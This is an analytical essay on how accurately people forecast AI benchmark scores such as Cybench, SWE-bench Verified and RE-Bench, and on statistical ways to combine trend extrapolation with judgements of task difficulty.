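The median FrontierMath forecast was within a point of the result, which makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were. OpenAI announced o3's much higher score while the survey was open. The AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey, counts 138 ranked forecasters who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it. The median of the earlier forecasts was about 30 points too low, and the median of the later ones was about 10 points too high. The combined median fell between the two and happened to be close to the result.

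People's general views on AI did not predict how well they forecast. Those who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. The second group scored slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### Two explanations for the Cybench forecast

Epoch AI's reviewer suggested that the median Cybench forecast was too low because some respondents had reasoned from the benchmark's difficulty instead of extending its trend, and because many expected companies to withhold high scores. A high score on a hacking benchmark suggests that a model could carry out real cyberattacks, which would bring the company more scrutiny.

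Both are the reviewer's guesses, based on a few dozen written explanations. Roughly 300 other people answered the Cybench question without giving reasons, and their reasons may have been different.

The medians suggest that something lowered the Cybench forecasts. In log-odds, the median respondent expected a gain of 1.5 on OSWorld but only 1.1 on Cybench, and the actual gains were both about 2.1. If respondents had expected the same gain on Cybench as on OSWorld, their median forecast would have been 71% instead of 62%. But either explanation could account for this difference, and OSWorld is only a rough comparison because most of its tasks changed during the year.

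The worry about secrecy is much easier to turn into a number than the claim that the tasks are hard. Suppose a forecaster's median estimate is that the best system will be able to solve 75% of the tasks, with an 80% interval of 55% to 88%. She also sees a 30% chance that companies will publish no score above 50%. Her median for the best published score is then 67%, eight points lower. Anyone who thinks 30% is too high can recalculate the median with another figure.

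Anthropic did publish the score that settled the question. The survey's other answers also give some reason to doubt that many respondents feared secrecy. The median respondent saw a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk during the year, which a company trying to hide its models' cybersecurity abilities would be unlikely to do.

### Two views of OSWorld

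On OSWorld, respondents who saw the tasks as engineering problems gave higher forecasts than those who thought that the tasks needed vision.

Binksmith and colleagues show that the survey's background notes contained a reason to doubt that poor vision would hold scores down. The notes listed four ways for a system to receive information about the screen, one of which used no images. GPT-4 had set the first record, 12.24% in April 2024, using only that format.

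Extending the trend would not have settled the disagreement. An S-curve through 12.24% in April 2024 and 24.5% in December 2024 gives about 54% for December 2025, below the survey's median. If the second score had come out two months earlier, the same method would have given 70%. The respondents who talked about engineering problems were closer to the truth, but they had no rule for producing a number either.

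### Would a trend have done better on Cybench?

If arguments about difficulty caused the Cybench miss, a forecast based only on extending the trend should have come much closer. Pimpale and colleagues published such a forecast in February 2025, a month after the survey closed. Using their two-step method, they predicted a Cybench score of 66% for January 2026 with strong elicitation and 55% with weak elicitation.

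So this extrapolation was also far too low. At 66%, it was only four points above the survey's median, which was 20 points below the actual score.

| Benchmark | Fitted trend, for January 2026 | Survey median, for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the curve and the respondents were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. Since the curve didn't use anyone's opinion of the tasks, such opinions are unlikely to be the main cause of either error.

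On RE-Bench the respondents did far better than the curve. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too low, because METR had put little effort into elicitation when it produced the scores they used. The survey showed respondents a record of about 0.6, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had set with the best of 128 half-hour attempts at each problem. A forecast of 0.73 for a year later would have looked very low to them. These different starting points probably explain much of the gap between the two forecasts.

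The written explanations for the RE-Bench forecasts offer some support for extrapolating past trends. Respondents who forecast less than 0.9 mostly gave no real reason, and one called their forecast a naive guess. Those who forecast 1.2 or more expected companies to train heavily for such tasks. Those in between relied somewhat more on past rates of improvement, and the result fell in their range. But Epoch AI's reviewer noticed that different extrapolations gave different forecasts, and it was not always clear which data people had used.

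Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when scores would reach certain levels. Their best guess for 90% on Cybench was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. An S-curve through 66% in January 2026 and 90% in December reaches 82% in about July, so the actual score came roughly half a year early. For a score of 1 on RE-Bench, their best guess was also December 2026, and systems passed it at least a year before that. Their interval of August 2025 to May 2033 contained the right answer but was too wide for most planning.

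They had warned of one likely reason for the Cybench error. Almost all their data came from models without reasoning training, and they said that models which spend more computing time on reasoning might improve faster than the forecast. By May 2025 there was evidence of this on similar tasks. Binksmith and colleagues reported that o1 had scored 23% and o3 58% on OpenAI's own collection of professional hacking challenges. That is a gain of 1.5 in log-odds from one model to the next, more than the median respondent expected on Cybench in a year.

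But the same method, with the same gap in its data, had overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, so raising every extrapolation would not have fixed the problem.

### The wrong starting score

Respondents were also given too low a starting score for Cybench. The survey listed the best score as 35%, set by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested AI models, had already measured 45% for o1. The difference is four of the 40 tasks.

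The median forecast of 62% is 1.11 higher in log-odds than 35%. Adding 1.11 to the log-odds of 45%, which are −0.20, gives 0.91, or a score of 71%. The wrong starting score could therefore explain about nine of the 20 missing points.

That figure applies if respondents added an expected gain to the latest score. Respondents who instead chose a final score that felt right might have written the same number after seeing 45%. Those who extended a trend might have raised their forecasts by more than nine points, because a higher latest score also makes the trend steeper.

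On SWE-bench Verified, the error may have gone the other way. Some respondents started from the 71.7% that OpenAI had announced for o3, although the survey's judges did not accept that score. Going from 71.7% to the median forecast of 88% is a gain of 1.06 in log-odds. The same gain from 62%, the best valid score at the end of December, gives 83%, two points above the result. This explains at most part of the error, since other respondents started from the 55% that the survey had first given them.

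The respondents who expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified had reasons similar to the claim that Cybench was hard. They said that its tasks suited reasoning models, that companies trained their models to do well on it, and that benchmarks tend to saturate quickly once scores start rising steeply. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks these reasons are broadly right, and was slightly puzzled that scores did not end up closer to 90%. Faulty tasks are an unlikely cause, because models had together solved 87% of the problems at least once. None of the respondents' reasons includes a rate of increase, so a forecast can be seven points too high even if all of them are right.

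The rules for counting attempts also differed between benchmarks. Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, a copy of the question on a play-money betting site, gives the full rules for Cybench. A system could make up to ten attempts at each task, because human teams in hacking competitions can usually submit several answers. A respondent who assumed that only one attempt counted, as on SWE-bench Verified, might have forecast too low as a result.

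The result itself is slightly uncertain. Ajeya Cotra, who also took part in the survey, notes on Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic had set up only 39 of the 40 tasks, and that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of those 39. Its score on all 40 would be 80% if it failed the missing task and 82.5% if it solved it.

### How much of the miss is left

A forecaster can combine these corrections. Going from 35% to Pimpale and colleagues' 66% is a gain of 1.28 in log-odds, and the same gain from 45% gives 75%. The gain that respondents expected on OSWorld would give 79%. The combined forecasts still miss by three to seven points, or one to three tasks on a benchmark of 40.

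By this calculation, arguments about difficulty and worries about secrecy together lowered the median by between four and nine points. The wrong starting score had at least as large an effect, but nobody mentioned it in their explanation because they didn't know it was wrong.

Hindsight makes these corrections look better than they are. Once we know the result was 82%, it is easy to look for errors that made the forecast too low and stop when the corrected forecast is close to that, and nobody has looked as hard for errors that made the forecast too high.

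The people who did best on Cybench don't teach us much about method either. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project did particularly well on it compared with other respondents, but one of them did worst on SWE-bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench, in each case because they expected too much progress. They may have done well on Cybench simply because they expected fast progress on every benchmark, and that expectation helped most on Cybench.

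### A panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute asks similar questions of a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. The panelists take more care than most survey respondents. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert forecast as 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. After the survey closed on 20 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast about five years early.

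This large miss involved only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment below the post. The median forecast for 2026 amounted to solving about two of them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about one time in twenty. Luck is an unlikely explanation, but it is more likely than that figure suggests because the record is the best result from many models.

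The comment adds that when the panel answered, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, and they had solved three different problems between them. For FrontierMath, the share of problems that at least one model had solved gave a useful upper limit on the next few months' progress. Here the same method would have given a range of 7% to 20%, but the next record was far above 20%.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest reported horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos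 Preview.

The panel's figures are close to METR's older, slower trend. Growth from 1.5 to 3.5 hours between 20 April and 31 December requires a doubling about every 209 days, and METR's original estimate was 207. A doubling every four months, which fits recent models better, would have given a forecast of about 6.4 hours. The panel members may have reached their numbers differently, but a forecaster who extended the trend from too long a time window would have made much the same mistake, even with no view on how hard the tasks were.

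Their longer-term forecasts implied slower progress than either trend. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. At 207 days per doubling, the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027. Anyone who agreed with both of the experts' median forecasts would have to believe that each doubling will take more than two years after 2026. That slowdown is possible, but it is a strong claim, and it is easy to miss without doing the arithmetic.

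### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran their survey again, with a closing date of 25 January 2026. It again covered benchmark scores, AI companies' revenues and public opinion. Some of its capability questions do not depend on a single benchmark, which protects them if one test becomes saturated or proves faulty.

One of these asks for the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by the end of 2026. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* copies the question and its rules. If Epoch AI changes its method or rescales the index, the judges will use the latest official scores and may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. In March 2026, bettors on Manifold, who are a different group from the survey's respondents, put a 62% chance on a score of 170 or more, with a median of about 172.

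The record was 162.5 in September, and Epoch AI's trend line gives 169.9 for the end of the year, above Cotra's forecast of 169 and below the Manifold median.

To resolve another question, Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, the judges take the models that set records during the previous twelve months, fit a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons, and calculate the doubling time from its slope. One Manifold user calculated a doubling time of 3.7 months from the seven records in the year up to Claude Opus 4.6. The median of the odds in March was about 3.9 months.

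Asking for a rate makes the answer less dependent on one lucky result at the end of the year, but makes the question harder to think about. Suppose the horizon goes from 5 hours to 20 hours in a year, which is two doublings. If it rises steadily, the doubling time is six months, but if it stays near 5 hours until September and then jumps, the fitted line can have a quite different slope. A forecaster therefore has to predict when the records will come as well as how high they will go.

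In January, Cotra published her own forecasts for 2026. Her median for METR's longest 50% horizon was 24 hours, up from 4 hours and 49 minutes. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her software engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative. By then, METR had given Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, although on a newer version of its tasks.

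She has had more trouble scoring her forecasts about tasks that have no benchmark. In January she was fairly sure that in 2026 no AI system would write from scratch a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal would publish. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she says she later decided this forecast had failed, but then looked more closely and found the case more ambiguous.

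Her forecast for the index has held up much better than her forecast for the time horizon, although she made both on the same day and both started from existing trends. The two forecasts were also slightly inconsistent. She expected the index to rise by 15 points, which by Epoch AI's rule of thumb means three doublings of the time horizon, to about 39 hours. But her median forecast for the time horizon was 24 hours, or 2.3 doublings, and she gave only about a 20% chance to 40 hours or more.

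## Combining a trend with a difficulty judgement

A forecaster who has extended a trend and also read the tasks may have two different estimates of the same score. Without a rule for combining them, she will probably keep whichever she finds more persuasive, or lower the trend's estimate by an amount that feels right. A weighted average works when her judgement is a second estimate of the score, but a mixture works better when she thinks some obstacle might stop progress.

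### Weighting each estimate by its accuracy

In the worked example where the best score is now 35%, the trend gives 71% for next year, or 0.9 in log-odds. Suppose the forecaster reads the tasks and expects 40%, or −0.4 in log-odds. She treats both numbers as noisy estimates of next year's score, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of 0.8 for the trend and 1.6 for her judgement.

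The usual rule weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, which is the standard deviation squared. The judgement's variance is 2.56, four times the trend's 0.64, so the trend gets 80% of the weight and the judgement gets 20%:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (−0.4) = 0.64

This converts back to a score of about 65%. The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√(1/0.64 + 1/2.56), or 0.72, which gives an 80% interval of 43% to 83%. If both estimates are right on average and their errors are independent, these weights give the smallest expected squared error.

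The difficulty judgement would be a strange forecast by itself, because it gives a 45% chance of a score below today's 35%, and the best score can't normally fall. The combined forecast gives only a 4% chance of this, and the forecaster can reassign that 4% to a score of 35% without changing the median.

The forecast depends largely on the two standard deviations. It would be 56% if they were equal and 47% if they were swapped. The forecaster should therefore estimate them from the past errors of each kind of forecast, not from how confident she feels.

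Pimpale and colleagues' trend forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench missed by about 0.5 and 0.9 in log-odds. The root mean square of these errors is 0.7, so 0.8 is a reasonable standard deviation for a trend forecast about a year ahead. But two errors are very little evidence, and even a standard deviation estimated from ten could easily be wrong by a quarter.

The evidence on difficulty judgements is less direct. The doctoral students in Park and colleagues' experiment missed by 19.6 points on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1 in log-odds near the middle of the scale. They were predicting the scores of existing models, whereas a forecast for next year's models also has to allow for a year of unknown progress. A standard deviation of 1.6 is therefore plausible, but still a guess.

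Past errors can also reveal a bias. If the forecaster's earlier difficulty judgements were too low by 0.6 on average, she should raise this one from −0.4 to 0.2 before combining it with the trend. The combined forecast is then 68%.

### When both estimates rest on the same scores

The weights above are wrong if the two errors tend to go in the same direction. Suppose today's 35% is too low because nobody has given the models good tools. The trend then starts too low. A forecaster who has watched the same models fail will also think the tasks are harder than they are, so the score she predicts from their difficulty will be too low.

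If r is the correlation between the two errors, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the trend and the judgement, the best weight for the judgement is

(s₁² − r s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂)

| Correlation between errors | Weight on the judgement | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 65% |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 71% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the judgement should get no weight. This is the earlier problem of counting difficulty twice, expressed as a correlation. Above 0.5 the weight becomes negative, which would mean raising the forecast because the tasks look hard. Nobody knows the correlation well enough to justify that, so a forecaster who suspects a high value should use the trend alone.

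A correlation of 0.5 between the trend's errors and the difficulty judgement's errors is plausible. The fitted trend and the survey's median were both too low on Cybench and both too high on SWE-bench Verified. This is weak evidence, because two benchmarks can't establish a correlation and some of the survey's respondents weren't judging difficulty.

### An obstacle that may or may not exist

Suppose the forecaster has a more specific reason for doubt. The benchmark has 300 tasks, and 180 of them require a model to read technical drawings. The best system has solved 105 of the other 120 tasks and none of the 180. If models don't learn to read such drawings before the deadline, the score will end up near 120/300, or 40%. She thinks companies are already working on the skill, so she estimates a 30% chance that models will still lack it at the end of the year.

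She thinks the score will probably be either near 40% or well above it. Averaging 40% with 71% would produce a forecast in the fifties or sixties, so she uses a mixture to keep the two cases separate. She gives a 30% chance to a narrow distribution centred on 40%, with an 80% interval of 36% to 45%, and a 70% chance to the trend forecast.

| | Trend alone | Weighted average | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
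| Median | 71% | 65% | 61% |
| 80% interval | 47% to 87% | 43% to 83% | 38% to 85% |
| Chance of a score below 45% | 8% | 12% | 33% |
| Chance of 45% to 60% | 18% | 25% | 16% |
| Chance of a score above 85% | 15% | 6% | 10% |

The medians of the weighted average and the mixture differ by only four points, but a score below 45% is nearly three times as likely under the mixture. A score above 85% is also more likely, because the mixture leaves the trend forecast unchanged if the obstacle disappears. Someone who needs only a single number could use either. A company that has to be ready for a high score, or a test builder who wants to know whether the benchmark will last, would plan differently depending on which they used.

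The mixture's median also falls unevenly as the chance of an obstacle rises. It is 69% when that chance is 10%, 61% at 30%, and 45% at 50%. Two forecasters who disagree slightly about that chance can therefore publish very different medians even though their full distributions are fairly similar.

New results change the probabilities in a mixture in a predictable way. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the best score will still be below 42% in six months if the obstacle is real, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the score does stay below 42%, the chance of the obstacle rises from 30% to

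(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 66%

Finding a basis for the 30% is harder. Ott and colleagues found that about 35% of the score histories they sorted levelled off early, but nobody has measured how many of those stalled because of a missing skill.

Computer chips are one case where a foreseen obstacle did end a long trend. According to *Model Combination and Adjustment*, the speed at which a chip performs one operation after another had risen for decades. Reasoning from physics suggested that power use and heat would stop the rise in about 2005, and the trend broke in 2004. A comment on the post describes a search of the industry's old planning reports, which found warnings that chips might reach a limit between 2003 and 2005 but no prediction that they definitely would. The reports from 2001 to 2005 still listed speeds that proved far too high, though the industry described those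 as targets. A forecaster at the time could have expressed the warning as a mixture of two forecasts, one where the trend continued and one where it ended, because relying on either alone would have required more confidence than the evidence allowed.

### Tasks that AI systems cannot do yet

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that the choice of method should depend on what AI systems can already do. Extrapolation is often more reliable for predicting the rate of progress on tasks they can do at some minimal level. For tasks they can't do at all, or do very poorly, he thinks it is much better to reason from first principles about how hard the task is to automate.

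His main evidence is a series of forecasts that assumed future AI would resemble the AI of the time. In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well where a programmer could write rules for every contingency. Systems that learn from data soon made such rules unnecessary. In 2016 Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It left out programming, mathematics and answering questions, which were among AI's most prominent abilities nine years later.

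Erdil's alternative begins with the human brain, the training data available for each task, and the cost of telling a model whether it has succeeded. For any cognitive task that a brain can do, he lists four things that should together be enough to build a neural network that does it:

- Computing power of 10¹⁵ operations per second while the network runs, which is roughly the estimated rate of the brain.
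- 10²⁴ operations for training, since a person lives for about a billion seconds by the age of 30.
- A training algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, a limit he takes from the size of the genome, which takes far fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations to find through a process like evolution.
- As much training data as a person receives in a lifetime.

For most tasks, he thinks developers can already supply everything on this list except the algorithm. To estimate when they will find it, he assumes this will take a total amount of computing somewhere between what people have used so far, probably 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵ operations, with each tenfold step in that range equally likely. He expects the total used to grow 1,000-fold, or three steps, by the end of the decade. There are 15 steps from 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁵, so the chance of success is 3/15, or 20%. He halves this in case the model is wrong,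 which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true chance is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by spending more on training and running it.

### Reasons not to trust the first-principles number

The 20% comes mostly from the assumed range. If people had used only 10²⁶ operations so far, there would be 19 steps left and the chance would be 16%. Changing only the upper limit, from 10⁴⁵ to 10³⁵, would make the chance 60%. Erdil's condition is "much less" than 10⁴⁵, so a lower limit is quite possible, but there is no trend or set of past cases for choosing one.

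The calculation also can't be used to compare benchmarks, because its requirements are the same for every cognitive task. The 10% applies equally to a mathematics test and a test of using a computer. Erdil does rank tasks by when he expects AI to reach human level, but the ranking doesn't include the dates a forecaster needs. He expects AI to get there first where it has the largest advantage in data and the smallest disadvantage in algorithms. This puts scientific reasoning before perception and movement, for which people probably have more efficient algorithms.

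The track record is also one-sided, because Erdil describes several extrapolations that failed but doesn't count the first-principles forecasts that failed. The best-known forecast he mentions, Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction that human-level AI would arrive in 2029, is not yet due. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. That median is compatible with a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 but doesn't follow from it, so he must also have relied on other considerations.

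His criticism of extrapolation is stronger than his alternative. Forecasts based on the early scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, would have missed badly. Inverse-variance weighting already accounts for part of this problem without a sharp line between tasks that AI can and can't do, although there is no trend to weight when every score is zero. When scores on 300 problems go from 1% to 2%, luck alone gives the twelve-month forecast a standard deviation of about 1.7 in log-odds, compared with less than 0.5 when they go from 20% to 35%. If the forecaster adds the same allowance for a wrong curve in both cases, the trend gets 44% of the weight in the first case and 80% in the second.

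The difficulty judgement gets more weight only because the trend is worse, and its standard deviation is probably larger for tasks that nobody has seen a model do, so the combined forecast should be very wide. It need not be low. Erdil's reasoning about difficult tasks leads him to expect more progress than extrapolation predicts, whereas the survey respondents who discussed Cybench's difficulty used it as a reason to expect less.

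### The outside view

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) distinguish two ways to forecast. The inside view predicts an outcome from the details of the case, while the outside view starts with what happened in similar cases. Kahneman and Lovallo argue that people tend to treat their problem as unique and neglect statistics from past cases, which makes their plans too optimistic.

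Their best-known example is a school textbook that Kahneman's team was writing in Israel in the 1970s. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls that every member privately estimated one and a half to two and a half years to finish a draft, but the book took eight years. After they gave their estimates, he asked the team's curriculum expert about similar teams. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He had given an optimistic estimate himself a few minutes earlier because he hadn't thought to use what he knew about those teams.

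Kahneman calls the accuracy of that outside view "surely a fluke" and says it shouldn't count as evidence for the method. He generally advises starting from the record of similar cases and then adjusting for what is known about the present one.

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) proposes a rule for the size of that adjustment. The forecaster finds the average for the reference class and makes an intuitive estimate for her case. She then moves a fraction of the way from the average to her estimate, depending on how well she can predict such outcomes. To find the fraction, she estimates how often she could correctly pick which of two cases will have the higher result. If that share is p, the fraction is roughly 2p − 1.

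In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, but similar books sell 4,000 on average. He thinks he could rank 80% of pairs correctly, so the fraction is 0.6 and the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

The same calculation works for a benchmark. Suppose similar benchmarks gained an average of 1.5 in log-odds over a year, but the forecaster judges from the tasks that this one will gain only 0.2, rising from 35% to about 40%. If she could correctly rank 70% of pairs of benchmarks by their gains, the fraction is 0.4. The corrected gain is therefore 0.4 of the way from 1.5 to 0.2, which is 1.5 − 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.98, and gives a score of 59%. The method is useful when she has no record of her own errors, although people may overestimate how many pairs they could rank correctly. Kahneman and Tversky say that nobody had systematically tested the procedure.

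Their paper also cites studies in which the true value fell outside people's 98% intervals more than 25% of the time. Under standard statistical assumptions, a correlation of 0.4 between predictions and results justifies an interval only 8% narrower than the one for the whole reference class. Reading a benchmark's tasks should therefore narrow a forecast's interval very little, even for someone who judges their difficulty well.

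People are too optimistic when they plan their own projects, but forecasters of AI benchmarks are usually predicting other people's work, and in the cases described so far they more often expected too little progress than too much. The advice to look up similar cases still applies, but it doesn't settle which cases are similar. *Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends using several reference classes and weighting them by relevance, because people who each rely on a single class tend to argue about whose is right. Steinhardt did something like this for MATH.

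### When adjusting a statistical forecast helps

The largest study of such adjustments, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies: a drug company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. Software forecast demand for each product, and planners could then adjust the forecast, for example because they knew about a coming promotion. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often made forecasts worse. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones.

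*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper on the same companies, gives detailed figures for the three manufacturers. Errors are percentages of actual demand, and an adjustment counts as small if it was below the median size for adjustments in the same direction at the same company.

| | Upward adjustments | Downward adjustments |
|---|---|---|
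| Small ones in the right direction | 55% | 63% |
| Large ones in the right direction | 74% | 79% |
| Median error, before and after | 20.2%, then 17.6% | 20.7%, then 15.7% |
| Mean error, before and after | 29.1%, then 39.6% | 46.9%, then 26.6% |

Upward adjustments lowered the median error but raised the mean, because a few of them were extremely wrong. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report that all the manufacturers' adjustments together cut the mean error by 3.6 percentage points. If the manufacturers had made only the downward adjustments, the improvement would have been over 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing encouraged.

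The exact sizes deserve some caution. Davydenko and Fildes (2013) argue in *Measuring forecasting accuracy* that features of demand data make many common error measures poorly suited to judging such adjustments.

The working paper also tested, on held-out data, several ways to improve the planners' forecasts. One way was to average the planner's forecast with the software's. The planners had already seen the software's forecast, so theirs was not independent of it, and averaging the two just halved the planner's adjustment. For upward adjustments at the manufacturers, this cut the mean error from 42.5% to 38.1%. For downward adjustments, which had tended to be too small already, it raised the mean error from 29.8% to 49.3%. A benchmark forecaster who works out a trend, lowers it to get her "judgement", and then averages the two also halves her adjustment, which could make her forecast worse.

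Another idea, banning the smaller half of adjustments, raised the mean error for adjustments in both directions. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, part of a forecasting textbook, advises against small adjustments, but the working paper suggests that avoiding them may save time without improving accuracy. The textbook's advice to adjust only for important information that the model lacks has better support. Planners probably made large changes mainly when they had good evidence, such as a confirmed promotion. A forecaster who makes a large adjustment without such evidence shouldn't expect the same benefit.

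Adjustments also seem to help in economics. *The role of judgment in macroeconomic forecasting accuracy* (1990) compared three unadjusted models with four prominent forecasters who adjusted their models. The adjusted forecasts tended to be more accurate, with important exceptions.

Benchmark forecasting resembles this work in that a curve doesn't account for events outside its data. News that a company has started training for a missing skill is much like news of a promotion. But the planners forecast one week or one month ahead for hundreds of products and soon saw the results, while a benchmark forecaster may see only a handful of results a year, so she learns slowly whether her adjustments help. She also should not copy the preference for downward adjustments, which worked because the planners tended to be too optimistic about sales. Benchmark forecasters have more often been too low,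 so their downward adjustments probably need more scrutiny than their upward ones.

The retailer's planners raised their forecasts, which increased the mean error from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin found that the planners were often estimating how much stock they would need to avoid running out, rather than expected demand. A company's safety team could make the same mistake if it wants a score that AI systems are unlikely to exceed. It should report that score as the 90th percentile of its forecast, without raising the median.

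### Writing the adjustment down

A forecaster who wants to depart from a trend because the tasks look hard can first write down the trend forecast with its interval, and then answer four questions:

1. Which meaning of "hard" does she intend: a later start, a slower rise, a lower ceiling or wider uncertainty?
2. What evidence does she have that the past scores don't already reflect?
3. How large is the adjustment, and how did she calculate it?
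4. Which result, by which date, would show that her reason was wrong?

For the benchmark with technical drawings, her answers might be:

> The trend gives a median of 71%, with an 80% interval of 47% to 87%. Progress may start later than the trend implies, because models may not learn to read technical drawings this year. No system has solved any of the 180 tasks with drawings, which the total score doesn't show. I therefore give a 30% chance that the score stays near 40% and otherwise follow the trend, which lowers the median to 61%. If any system solves 30 of the tasks with drawings by the end of June, I will go back to the trend.

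If she can't answer the second question, the adjustment should be zero. If she can't answer the third, she has reason to look for more evidence but can't make a new forecast yet.

She should score both the original trend forecast and the adjusted one when the result comes in. The adjustment will have helped if the benchmark score is 40% and hurt if it is 75%. One result is little evidence of whether her adjustments are any good, but after ten or twenty she can estimate the bias and standard deviation of each kind of forecast and use them to set the weights.
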